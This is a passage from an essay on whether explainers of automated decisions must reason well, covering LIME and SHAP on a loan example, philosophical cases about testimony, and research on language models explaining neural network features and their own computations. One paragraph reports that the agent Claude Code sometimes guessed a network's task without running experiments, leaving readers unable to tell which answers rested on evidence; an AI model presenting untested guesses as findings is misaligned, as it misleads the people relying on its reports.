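Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing, so it seemed trustworthy. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. As with the snow behind the wolves, a fixed procedure found what the classifier relied on, and a person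 recognised the problem.

The loan is small enough to show where this can go wrong. Let the three features be whether the income is high enough, whether the debt is low enough and whether there is a guarantor. There are eight combinations, so the formula can be fitted to all of them without sampling. If they all count equally, the best fit is

g = 0.75 × guarantor + 0.25 × income + 0.25 × debt.

Each weight is the difference a feature makes to the share of combinations that the bank approves. The bank approves all four combinations with a guarantor and one of the four without, so the guarantor's weight is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. For both income and debt, the shares are three out of four and two out of four.

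| Income high enough | Debt low enough | Guarantor | Bank's decision | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0.5 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.25 |

The applicant is in the third row. According to the formula, low debt raised their score by 0.25, and a higher income would have raised it by the same amount. In fact, a higher income would have reversed the refusal, while changing their debt would have made no difference. The weight for debt correctly describes the eight combinations as a group but is misleading about this refusal. SHAP's scores had a similar fault.

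Equal counting leaves out LIME's closeness step, which helps here. Suppose that each feature on which a combination differs from the applicant makes it count for one ninth as much. The weights become 0.91 for the guarantor, 0.81 for income and 0.09 for debt, which is much nearer the truth. But the same setting does harm in the case of the second applicant, who also has a low income and no guarantor but owes £12,000:

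| Applicant | How combinations count | Guarantor | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Equally | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Close ones count more | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Second | Equally | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Close ones count more | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With the closeness step, income and debt both look almost irrelevant. Changing them together reverses the refusal, but that combination differs from the original application in two ways, so it gets very little weight. Choosing a good setting for each applicant would require already knowing roughly how the features combine, which is what LIME is supposed to help people find out.

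Somebody therefore has to notice when the weights are misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a system is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user. With equal counting, the loan formula accounts for about 73% of the variation in the bank's decisions. An applicant who saw that figure would learn that the explanation was inexact, but not that the problem was debt. A loan officer could find that out by resubmitting the file with a different debt, if she thought to check. The bank's developers are better placed than both, because they can test the method on rules whose answers they already know before anyone relies on it.

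LIME normally draws a random sample, and Páez points out that repeating the sampling can produce a different explanation of the same output. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that people should take this uncertainty into account before trusting LIME's explanations. Developers also have many settings to choose from, and they may not choose neutrally. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post, reports the argument that a company which refuses someone a loan has little reason to reveal how to get the decision reversed. LIME and SHAP can explain the same prediction in very different ways, so the company could pick an explanation that is faithful by some definition but still hides what it wants hidden. In the second applicant's case, it would only have to give the close combinations more weight.

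### The creationist teacher

LIME does not understand what its weights mean. Philosophers have discussed the related question of whether people can pass on knowledge they don't have. The best-known example is Jennifer Lackey's, which Carter and Nickel discuss in detail in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella, a devout primary school teacher, believes in creationism on faith. She accepts that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and thinks her job is to teach whatever the evidence best supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and they now seem to know something that Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it.

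If this is right, an explainer doesn't have to believe what it conveys, so people who rely on a language model's account of a solver's result don't first have to settle whether the model believes anything. But Stella's case doesn't show that an explainer can do without reasoning, because she judged which sources were reliable, understood them and prepared accurate notes. Had she done any of this badly, the children might have learned something false.

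In another of Carter and Nickel's examples, Rupert's internet connection has failed and he has lost his voice, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the provider for him. Ian repeats the instructions without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the router. Some philosophers wouldn't count this as testimony, because Ian is acting more like an answering machine than someone who vouches for what he says. That comparison makes the case relevant to whether an explainer must reason well. Rupert needed accurate instructions, and Ian could deliver them without understanding them.

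One reply is that somebody earlier in the chain must have known. The technician understood routers, and the biologists whose work Stella read believed in evolution. Carter and Nickel try to answer this with another case. Three physicists hold a religious belief that would be false if a certain particle existed. One of them observes the particle, the other two replicate the result, and a journal publishes it. Stella then teaches it to an older class. None of the physicists believes the result, so nobody in the chain knows it, yet the students seem to learn that the particle exists.

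Even in this chain, the physicists reasoned well. They designed careful experiments and drew the conclusion that their data supported, although they didn't accept it. Robert Audi raises a different problem. If Stella would teach anything her school required, true or false, her word alone is not a safe basis for knowledge. If the children have separate grounds for thinking that the school teaches only what is true, their knowledge doesn't rest entirely on her word. The same problem applies to machines. A printer will print whichever lending rule is loaded, last year's or the current one, so an applicant who relies on the printout is relying on the bank to have loaded the right file.

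### Knowing why and understanding why

Alison Hills, writing mainly about morality, thinks that understanding is harder to pass on than knowledge. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* describes her view that understanding why something is wrong means having a set of abilities, including the ability to follow and give explanations and to draw one's own conclusions. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) considers the comparison with practical skills. People can learn facts by being told them, but it is difficult to learn to swim from somebody's explanation.

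Suppose the bank tells the first applicant that it refused the loan because their income was under £40,000 and they had no guarantor. The applicant can't tell from this whether the bank would lend to someone with an income of £45,000 and a debt of £12,000, because the explanation doesn't mention debt. On a view like Hills's, the applicant knows the reason for the refusal but has only a limited understanding of it.

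Páez also thinks that people show understanding by what they can do, such as saying what would have happened if things had been different. He complains that LIME and similar methods identify the relevant features without showing why they were relevant. In an experiment he cites, by van der Waa and colleagues, participants who saw only counterfactual examples were no better at identifying the decisive factor, or at predicting the system's advice in new situations, than participants who saw no explanation. Rules helped participants identify the factor but not predict the advice. Páez therefore prefers simplified models of the whole system, such as small decision trees, though he accepts that these are never exactly true of the original system.

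In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett questions the contrast between knowing why and understanding why. Philosophers often say that someone who knows that faulty wiring burned a house down, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire, knows why the house burned down without understanding why. Hazlett thinks it would be just as natural for this person to say that they don't really know why, or that they understand why but don't get how the fire started. He also describes arguments that understanding can be easy and that learning from experts can be hard work. Someone who comes home to a torn pillow and a dog chewing a scrap of it understands what happened at once. Someone learning from an expert has to interpret what the expert says and judge whether to believe it.

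Even if Hills is right, her view doesn't show that the explainer has to reason. She describes a limit on what a listener can get from being told something, however clever the speaker is. The applicant has to make the connections themselves, and an explainer can help by providing more cases to learn from. A web page could do this without reasoning, by rerunning the bank's rule whenever the applicant types in a new income or debt. The applicant could then discover that the debt limit matters once their income is high enough.

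### Whether the reasoning has only moved

Defenders of the original argument can reply that even in these examples, reliable explanations come from good reasoning, which the designer did beforehand or the reader does afterwards. Someone decided how many steps a guarantor should count for, and Ribeiro and colleagues worked out why nearby inputs are a useful guide to a decision. A reader had to realise that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

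This is true, but if it only means that somebody reasoned well at some point, it is also true of thermometers. People can rely on a thermometer because physicists and manufacturers reasoned well about heat, and the thermometer itself doesn't have to reason. The original claim was that the explainer itself must reason well. If any good reasoning in its history is enough, the claim no longer rules out any explainer that people would seriously consider using, and a bank can't use it to choose between them.

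A procedure is reliable only in the cases that its designer's reasoning covers. The blind search tries every version of a file in order of distance, so the first one approved must be the nearest. This holds for every applicant and every system that always gives the same answer to the same file. LIME's designers argued that a linear formula can describe a system well in a small enough neighbourhood. Whether it does so for a particular applicant depends on the system, and nobody has established that in advance. So LIME, unlike the blind search, needs a check on each case, or at least a good record on similar cases.

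A program could also do part of that check by measuring the fit, repeating the sampling and changing each feature in turn to see whether the decision changes. That would correct the mistake about the first applicant's debt, but not the one about the second applicant. A designer who foresaw this could make the program test pairs of features, but it might then miss an interaction among three. At some point, the designer must use a method proven to be correct, accept some errors or have someone look at the difficult cases.

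Moving the reasoning to the reader helps the argument less, because one of its premises was that nobody can count on the audience to do the inference. Readers' reasoning can replace the explainer's only if they can reliably work out what the weights mean, and in that case the explainer doesn't have to reason. Whether they can depends on who they are. In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, people without expertise in machine learning used LIME to pick the better of two classifiers, so many people can make some useful inferences. But those people were comparing classifiers for a study, while a refused applicant has one letter and usually can't run the system again.

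### Choosing an explanation for a particular person

The objection is weaker when an explainer has to choose between several true explanations. A blind search could tell the first applicant either to find a guarantor or to earn £10,000 more. The guarantor is the more useful suggestion for someone whose sister has offered to be one, while someone about to be promoted might prefer the higher income. Neither fact is in the file, and testing the bank's system would not reveal either.

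Several recent theories make the listener part of the definition of a good explanation. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from counterfactual explanations and argue that a good explanation also depends on how strongly the listener already believes each fact it could cite. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) similarly holds that someone needs an explanation only if their beliefs didn't lead them to expect the decision. An applicant who knew about the bank's income threshold already has an explanation for being refused, but may still wonder whether the threshold was the bank's actual reason.

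However, the best explanation sometimes repeats a fact the listener already knows. In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard give the example of Bob, who asks why a house caught fire. Bob knows that the roof was thatched and that it hadn't rained recently, but he doesn't know which of these can lead to a fire. The best answer is "it had a thatched roof", because it tells him that the roof mattered. To choose this answer, the speaker has to consider Bob's beliefs about causes as well as his beliefs about the house.

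Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by how much it helps the listener to achieve their goals:

goodness = expected reward after the explanation − expected reward before it.

Suppose a loan applicant has time either to pay off their debt or to ask their sister to be a guarantor, and is equally likely to do each. Only the guarantor would get them the loan. Approval is worth 1 and refusal 0, so their expected reward is 0.5. If the bank says they lacked a guarantor, they ask their sister and get the loan, so the explanation is worth 0.5. If the bank says their debts were the reason, they pay those off and are refused, so that explanation is worth −0.5. If the bank says only that their income was too low, that may not help them choose between the two plans, in which case the explanation is worth 0 even though it is faithful. The calculation is simple once someone has written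 down the applicant's options and beliefs, but finding those out is harder.

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that users can't be expected to solve this problem for themselves:

1. Different techniques answer different questions, so only some of them can resolve what a particular user is unsure about.
2. Users express their uncertainty in ordinary language, but most tools require someone to select a technique.
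3. The user therefore has to translate the question into a choice of technique.
4. One can't assume that users have the skill to do this reliably.
5. So users may select a technique that doesn't answer their question.

The translation is difficult because the applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" might want to know what to change, whether the bank has the wrong income on file, or whether it treats people like them unfairly. A contrastive explanation answers the first question but does little to answer the third. Vlases and Morrison count a developer who chooses the technique in advance as another kind of user, since developers may not know what people will want to ask.

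The fourth step has the least support. Vlases and Morrison note that researchers have had to compile a bank of typical questions to connect users' needs with techniques, and that people applying it found some of the questions hard to tell apart. They also say that researchers still need to test whether users really are unreliable at this. They propose using a language model to read the question and pass it to one of several specialised tools. They sketch a version for medical images, with four techniques and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the router, but don't compare it with simply showing users all the techniques. The router would face part of the same problem as the user, because it has only the words of the question, which may describe the uncertainty badly, though it could ask what the user meant.

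In this design, the language model reasons about the person and leaves the explanation of the decision to a separate tool. A bank with only a few kinds of applicant might not need the language model. It could ask "Could you find a guarantor?" on a form and use the answer to choose between two letters, or send everyone both explanations. Both solutions work because the bank can foresee what applicants might need. If there were 24 features and hundreds of possible contrastive explanations, the bank couldn't send them all, and a form that anticipated every applicant's situation would be hard to write.

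Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, use a mathematical model to show how hard it can be to find the right explanation for a listener. They treat the explainer's knowledge as a network of concepts. To explain an unfamiliar concept, the explainer has to find one the listener already knows and build a path from it to the new one. For example, an engineer could explain a random forest to a doctor by comparing it to getting several second opinions. If the engineer starts with the mathematics of training instead, they may run out of time before finding a concept they share.

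Suppose the explainer has N concepts, K of which the listener shares, and tries them one at a time. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

N / (K + 1).

An explainer who knows 300 concepts and shares 10 of them with the listener needs about 27 attempts. If they share only two, the explainer needs 100. An explainer who knows 600 concepts but still shares 10 needs about 55. Each attempt takes time, and repeated failure suggests that the two have less in common than they had hoped, so it can be rational to give up even though an explanation exists. Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust a system because nobody can explain it to them in the time available, and that greater expertise can make this more likely.

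They describe their assumptions as favourable to explanation, since everyone is honest and the listener accepts any path, however long. But the assumptions are unfavourable in one respect, because the explainer has beliefs about how many concepts the listener shares but doesn't know which ones, so it is again searching blindly. An engineer who knows she is talking to a doctor would try medical comparisons first and might need only two or three attempts. Reasoning about the listener could therefore avoid most of the failed attempts, which is the strongest argument so far for an explainer that reasons well.

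Skill at finding common ground is dangerous if the explainer hasn't first established what the decision depended on. Most people already believe that banks refuse applicants with debts, so "your debts were too high" connects easily to what the applicant already knows. An explainer that looked only for common ground might well choose that explanation, even if the debts hadn't affected the decision.

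## Reasoning ability and inside access when one model explains another

Researchers now use language models to find out what the internal features of large neural networks respond to and what effects those features have. They can test whether better reasoning gives better explanations by having different models explain the same features and comparing the results. These explainers have no rules to read, unlike the models that explained refusals under written policies.

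### Scoring a description of an internal feature

Researchers call this kind of work automated interpretability. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the target on a large collection of texts and pick out the passages on which one internal feature is most active.
2. Show those passages to the explainer and ask for a short description of what the feature responds to.
3. Give the description to a simulator, usually another language model, which predicts how active the feature will be on each word of some test passages.
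4. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity.

The score is the correlation between the two:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the feature's real activity on word i, pᵢ is the predicted activity, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly as the activity does, and 0 means they are no better than chance.

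Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give an example from Qwen3-4b, a small language model. A public database described one of its features as responding to English negative contractions that end in "n't". When they tested this, the feature responded to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't". Suppose, to simplify, that the feature's activity is 1 on "can't" and 0 on everything else:

| Word | Real activity | Predicted from "negative contractions" | Predicted from "the word can't" |
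|---|---|---|---|
| can't | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| won't | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| don't | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The broad description scores about 0.45 and the narrow one scores 1, but both would score 1 if the test passages contained neither "won't" nor "don't". The score therefore depends on the test passages as well as the description.

The score also covers only what activates a feature, not whether the feature affects the target's output.

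### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used this procedure at OpenAI, with GPT-4 explaining the much smaller GPT-2. It described all 307,200 of GPT-2's neurons, the small units that make up the network. OpenAI's summary reports that the average score rose with the explainer's capabilities, as the claim of degree predicts. GPT-4 still gave worse explanations than people. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a teaching page about this research, describes the improvement from larger explainers as slow.

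Scores also rose when Bills's team asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, checked how active the neuron was on them, and had GPT-4 revise its description. An explainer that thought of "won't" could use this process to correct the mistake about contractions. Thinking of "won't" takes some reasoning, but correcting the mistake also takes new information about how the neuron responds to the word.

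Most of the descriptions still scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Part of the problem was that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues also searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe. According to the Bau Lab page, these combinations scored 0.718 on average in one layer of the network, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. Some of this gain is unsurprising because they were searching for high scores, but it shows that the same explainer can do far better when given something different to explain. Scores also fell sharply when the model being explained was larger.

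Later research has therefore mostly described the features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates the target's internal activity into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied automated descriptions to millions of features like these.

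A description with a higher score isn't necessarily more useful for explaining decisions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted GPT-4's description of it and no others, and whether it had the causal role the description implied. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind.

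### How far the choice of explainer moves the score

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that larger explainers have continued to do better in research on sparse autoencoders. The paper's own experiments compare two explainers of roughly equal capability, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, so they can't show how much capability matters. But they do show how the effect of swapping explainers compares with the effects of researchers' other choices.

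For each choice, they measured how consistent the features' scores were:

consistency = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within features)

If each feature kept its score whichever option the researchers chose, consistency would be 1. If a feature's score under one option gave no clue to its score under another, it would be about 0. For the simulation score described above, the results on two target models were:

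| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| The explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| The source of the texts, such as Wikipedia or computer code | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Which texts the researchers drew from one source | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Swapping the explainer changed the scores a good deal, but drawing a different ten texts from the 100 that most activated a feature changed them much more. The descriptions stayed similar even when their scores changed, so much of the instability probably comes from the scoring. Results from one feature, or one draw of texts, are not enough to show that one explainer is better than another.

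Scores averaged over many features are steadier. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four sources of text, so a trend across many features can be real even though the scores for single features are unreliable. Consistency also depends on the type of score. When van der Ben and colleagues asked a model only to pick out the texts that contained the feature, the consistency between the two explainers rose to 0.75 and 0.85.

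*Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares two explainers that differ in capability, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Using the larger model didn't change which of three description styles scored best. However, the experiment was designed to compare the styles, and it changed the model that evaluated the descriptions along with the one that wrote them, so it gives little evidence about whether GPT-4o-mini explains as well as GPT-4o.

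### Explainers that run their own experiments

In the four-step procedure, the explainer sees a set of passages and writes its description in one go. Many newer explainers are agents that can choose tests, look at the results and revise their descriptions. SAGE, the system that corrected the description of the "can't" feature, starts with ten passages and four possible descriptions. For each description, it writes a text that should activate the feature and runs the target on it. It then accepts, rejects or refines the description, or tries another text.

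Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the one-pass procedure behind the public database, using GPT-5 as the explainer for both. They sampled ten features from each of four layers in each of three target models. Averaged over the 12 layers, the correlation-based score rose from about 0.64 to 0.71. A second score, which measures whether people or programs could use the description to write new text that activates the feature, rose from about 0.30 to 0.59. A larger gain on this score is expected, because SAGE performs almost exactly that task while it works. Ten features per layer is a small sample, but the second score rose in all 12 layers.

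Since GPT-5 was the explainer in both conditions, the improvement came from giving it more chances to gather and use evidence. In another example, the database described a feature as responding to programming terms for locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. SAGE tried "He turned the lock on the door" and found that the feature didn't respond to ordinary locks. If the ten passages that activated the feature most were all computer code, they couldn't have shown whether it responded to ordinary locks too.

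Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that an explainer matched human researchers' published explanations about equally well whether it designed its own experiments or answered in one go from a fixed set of results. The explainer, Claude Opus 4.1, had to describe the parts of six circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that carry out a task together. One circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When the explainer designed its own experiments, it used about 14 tool calls per component.

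The results may differ because the one-pass explainers received different information. GPT-5 had only passages that activated the feature, whereas Claude had the results of experiments in which researchers changed a component's activity and observed the effect on the output. This would suggest having experimental results matters more than choosing the experiments. But the comparison with published explanations may have been too crude to detect a difference, because the judge only had to match each description to one of a few published ones.

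A more serious fault was that Claude could list the components of the circuit for completing names, and their roles, from memory, without running any experiment. To test whether Claude was using the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the real ones. Accuracy changed little at first but fell substantially once scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. Claude was therefore using the evidence to some extent, although the test can't rule out that memory helped. The published explanations weren't always right either. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in a check on 150 texts, it attended most to that word only 42% of the time.

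Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided both problems by using 84 small networks whose components carry out known steps of known programs. One network calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Given c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. One of its components detects each "x" and another calculates the running fraction. The explainer is told which components matter, but not what they do. It observes a component, forms a hypothesis, and writes and runs code to test it. It can try up to three hypotheses per component.

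They tried four explainers on these networks. They also tested three of them on ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers:

| Explainer | Soundness of test plans (0–2) | Code that ran without errors | Quality of component descriptions (0–1) | Network's task identified | Arithmetic components fully explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
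| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% | 0.25 | 25% | Not tested |

The weakest model overall, Qwen3-Coder, was clearly the worst explainer, which supports the claim of degree. It was also the only one whose hypotheses often included details that its observations didn't support. There is no single ranking of the other three. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests but often failed to write code that would run them, so it had less evidence to work with. Newer models will probably make fewer coding mistakes.

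Gemini failed on the arithmetic components because it reasoned poorly. It often found a signal that correlated with the right answer and concluded that the component had produced the answer. Claude and GPT-5.4 were better at recognising components that looked important but made no difference when the researchers changed them. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but the result shows that doing well on small artificial networks doesn't guarantee doing well on a real one.

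All four explainers identified fewer tasks when Khan and colleagues removed the hypothesis-testing stage, with drops of 1 to 14 percentage points. A capable model doesn't always test its hypotheses unless it is required to. Claude Code, an agent free to choose its own method, changed a component and observed the effect in only 15 of 31 cases. In four others, it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. It still identified as many tasks as the version with required tests, although its descriptions of the components were worse. Someone reading only its statement of the task would not have known which answers rested on an experiment.

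More recent agents divide the work in other ways. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents one agent that searches for features that mark a category, such as French text, and another that explains them. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that changes a feature's activity to see how the target's output changes, and compares that effect with what activates the feature. Its explanations can therefore cover what a feature does, which the original four-step procedure left out. The agent also stores successful strategies for use on other features.

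### A simpler method that did better on images

If an explainer mainly needed better reasoning, language-model agents should beat fixed procedures. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, compared five methods of describing neurons in two networks that classify photographs. For 100 neurons from each network, they paid people to mark which photographs fitted each description. The score was again a correlation, this time between whether a photograph contained the thing described and how active the neuron was.

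One of the methods was MAIA, an agent that can look at the images that activate a neuron most, edit them and generate new ones. The winner was Linear Explanations, which fits a weighted list of concepts to a neuron's activity, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. For a fair comparison, the researchers limited it to one concept per neuron. It takes its concepts from a fixed list and relies on SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase matches a picture, to judge which photographs contain them. These are the average scores over both networks:

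| Method | How it produces a description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits one concept from a fixed list to all the neuron's activity | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches concepts to the neuron with an image-and-text model | 0.160 |
| MAIA | A language-model agent runs experiments on images | 0.125 |
| INVERT | Searches the labels of the photographs | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model writes a description from the most activating images | 0.120 |

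Oikarinen and colleagues think the language models did poorly partly because they focused on the images that activated a neuron most, which can make a description too specific. For example, if a neuron responds strongly to terriers and moderately to other dogs, "terriers" fits the top images but misses much of the neuron's activity. The researchers also found that the language models' descriptions varied more in quality and were sometimes very good. The agent was also expensive, costing about $65 to describe 100 neurons in one network and $116 in the other.

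The scoring may have favoured Linear Explanations, because SigLIP also helped to choose which photographs people saw and to correct their mistakes, though the method still came first on both networks when the researchers left SigLIP out of the correction. A better objection is that the language models were old. MAIA used GPT-4o, and Describe-and-Dissect used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Stronger models might well do better, especially if they were instructed to look at weak responses as well as strong ones. All the scores are low, so none of these descriptions would let anyone predict a neuron's activity well.

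The result is still a problem for the view that explainers must reason well. Linear Explanations only applies a fixed calculation to its evidence. It did better because its designers chose to fit all of a neuron's activity, whereas the agent, which was free to experiment, seems to have relied too heavily on the extremes.

### Training a model to explain its own workings

All the explainers so far learned about the target from its inputs, outputs and measured activity. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried feeding the target's internal activity directly into the explainer. Their hypothesis was that a model trained to explain its own computations would do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They tested it on three tasks:

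- **Feature descriptions:** the explainer receives an internal feature as a list of numbers and describes what activates it. For a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names".
- **Activation patching:** the target processes "Paris is the capital of", but the researchers replace some of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the target's answer will change, and to what.
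- **Input ablation:** the target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicts whether the answer would be different without the hint, and what it would be.

For each task, the researchers found the correct answers with an existing method, then trained the explainers to produce them, leaving the target unchanged. A model "explaining itself" is therefore a copy of the target with some extra training.

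The target for the feature descriptions was Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers inserted each feature into the explainer where a word would normally go, and used descriptions from a public database as the correct answers. They then tested the explainers on 1,550 features held out of training. They also tested them on full activations, meaning all the target's activity at one point in a text, and on the differences between full activations for pairs of similar texts. The explainers' training had included nothing like either of these input types.

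For the held-out features, GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each description matched the database. For the other two tests, a simulator predicted activity from the description, as in the four-step procedure. All scores are out of 100. The last column shows how similar each explainer's own internal activity was to the target's when both processed the same text:

| Explainer | Held-out features | Full activations | Differences | Similarity to target |
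|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 | 21.5% |
| Most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 | – |
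| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 | – |

The projection converts the target's activity into a form that fits Llama-3.1-70B, which represents each point in a text with twice as many numbers as the target does. In one version, the projection started from random numbers and improved only during the explainer's training. In the other, the researchers first adjusted it on ordinary text to bring its output as close as possible to the 70B model's own activity.

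The 70B model is the most capable explainer in the table, but the copy of the target beat it on all three tests. An untrained copy also beat it on full activations, although the untrained copy's score is the best of five attempts. The researchers trained the 70B model with a technique that adjusts fewer parameters, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the copy did about as well when trained the same way.

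The copy also needed less training. After seeing 0.8% of the examples, it had reached 71% of its final score on the held-out features, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B.

On the other two tasks, Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B as both targets and explainers. These are the percentages of answers that were completely correct:

| Task | Target | Trained copy of the target | The other model, trained | Target without training |
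|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Input ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Llama was the worse explainer overall, but it explained itself better than Qwen explained it. Neither model could explain much without training (last column). Untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer on only 8.6% of the questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that the answer changed on about half.

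### Access, ability and similarity

In the feature-description task, every explainer received the same internal feature from the target, so the results don't show that access matters more than ability. The 70B model had the information it needed but could barely interpret it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does offer related evidence for the importance of access, since models' self-explanations predicted their behaviour better than explanations by stronger outside models did.

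Llama-3-8B's results also count against the idea that a model has to be explaining itself, because it is a different model from the target, with the same design and similar training, and it did just as well. The projection results support the same conclusion. The 70B model's ability was the same in both versions, but the better translation closed about 83% of its gap to the copy on held-out features and 57% on full activations. By the simulator's score for the held-out features, it matched the copy, with 45.2 to the copy's 45.1. An explainer's success seems to depend on whether it represents things in a similar way to the target, and using a copy of the target is the easiest way to achieve this.

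Similarity between the explainer and the target doesn't fully account for the results. Qwen3-8B's internal activity had almost nothing in common with the target's, but the model still scored 70.3 on held-out features after training. It fell far behind only on full activations and differences, which were unlike its training examples. An explainer whose internal activity differs from the target's can apparently learn to explain familiar kinds of material, while a similar one can also explain unfamiliar kinds.

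Ability also mattered when the explainers were similar enough to the target. Li and colleagues repeated the held-out test with Gemma-2-9B as the target. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a version of the target with further training in following instructions, scored 57.1, while a copy of the target scored 43.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Nobody has yet tested how much ability would add in a much more capable model whose internal activity closely matches the target's. The projection was also a simple linear conversion, and a better one might have helped the 70B model more.

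On the patching task, a copy's advantage may instead come from working out what the target would do by going through much the same process, as people sometimes predict how they would answer a question by answering it. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B without showing it the replacement activity, its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still above the 54.1 that Llama achieved with the activity. The copy therefore can't have been relying mainly on reading the target's internal state. Going through a similar process could also explain the results with hints, where the explainers received no internal activity.

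A trained explainer also depends on the method that supplied its training answers. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest score, and attributed only about 27% of them to ordinary mistakes by the explainer and about 44% to vague or wrong descriptions in the database. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the database listed it as a feature for computational terms. If the same mistake had appeared consistently in the database, the explainer would probably have learned it in training.

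Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. For the hints, this only requires deleting the hint and asking the target again.

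## Whether models that reason better explain themselves more truthfully

Most people who use a language model can't look at its internal features or train another model to explain it, but they can ask it why it made a decision. If reasoning well were enough to explain well, the model's explanations should become more truthful as its reasoning improves.

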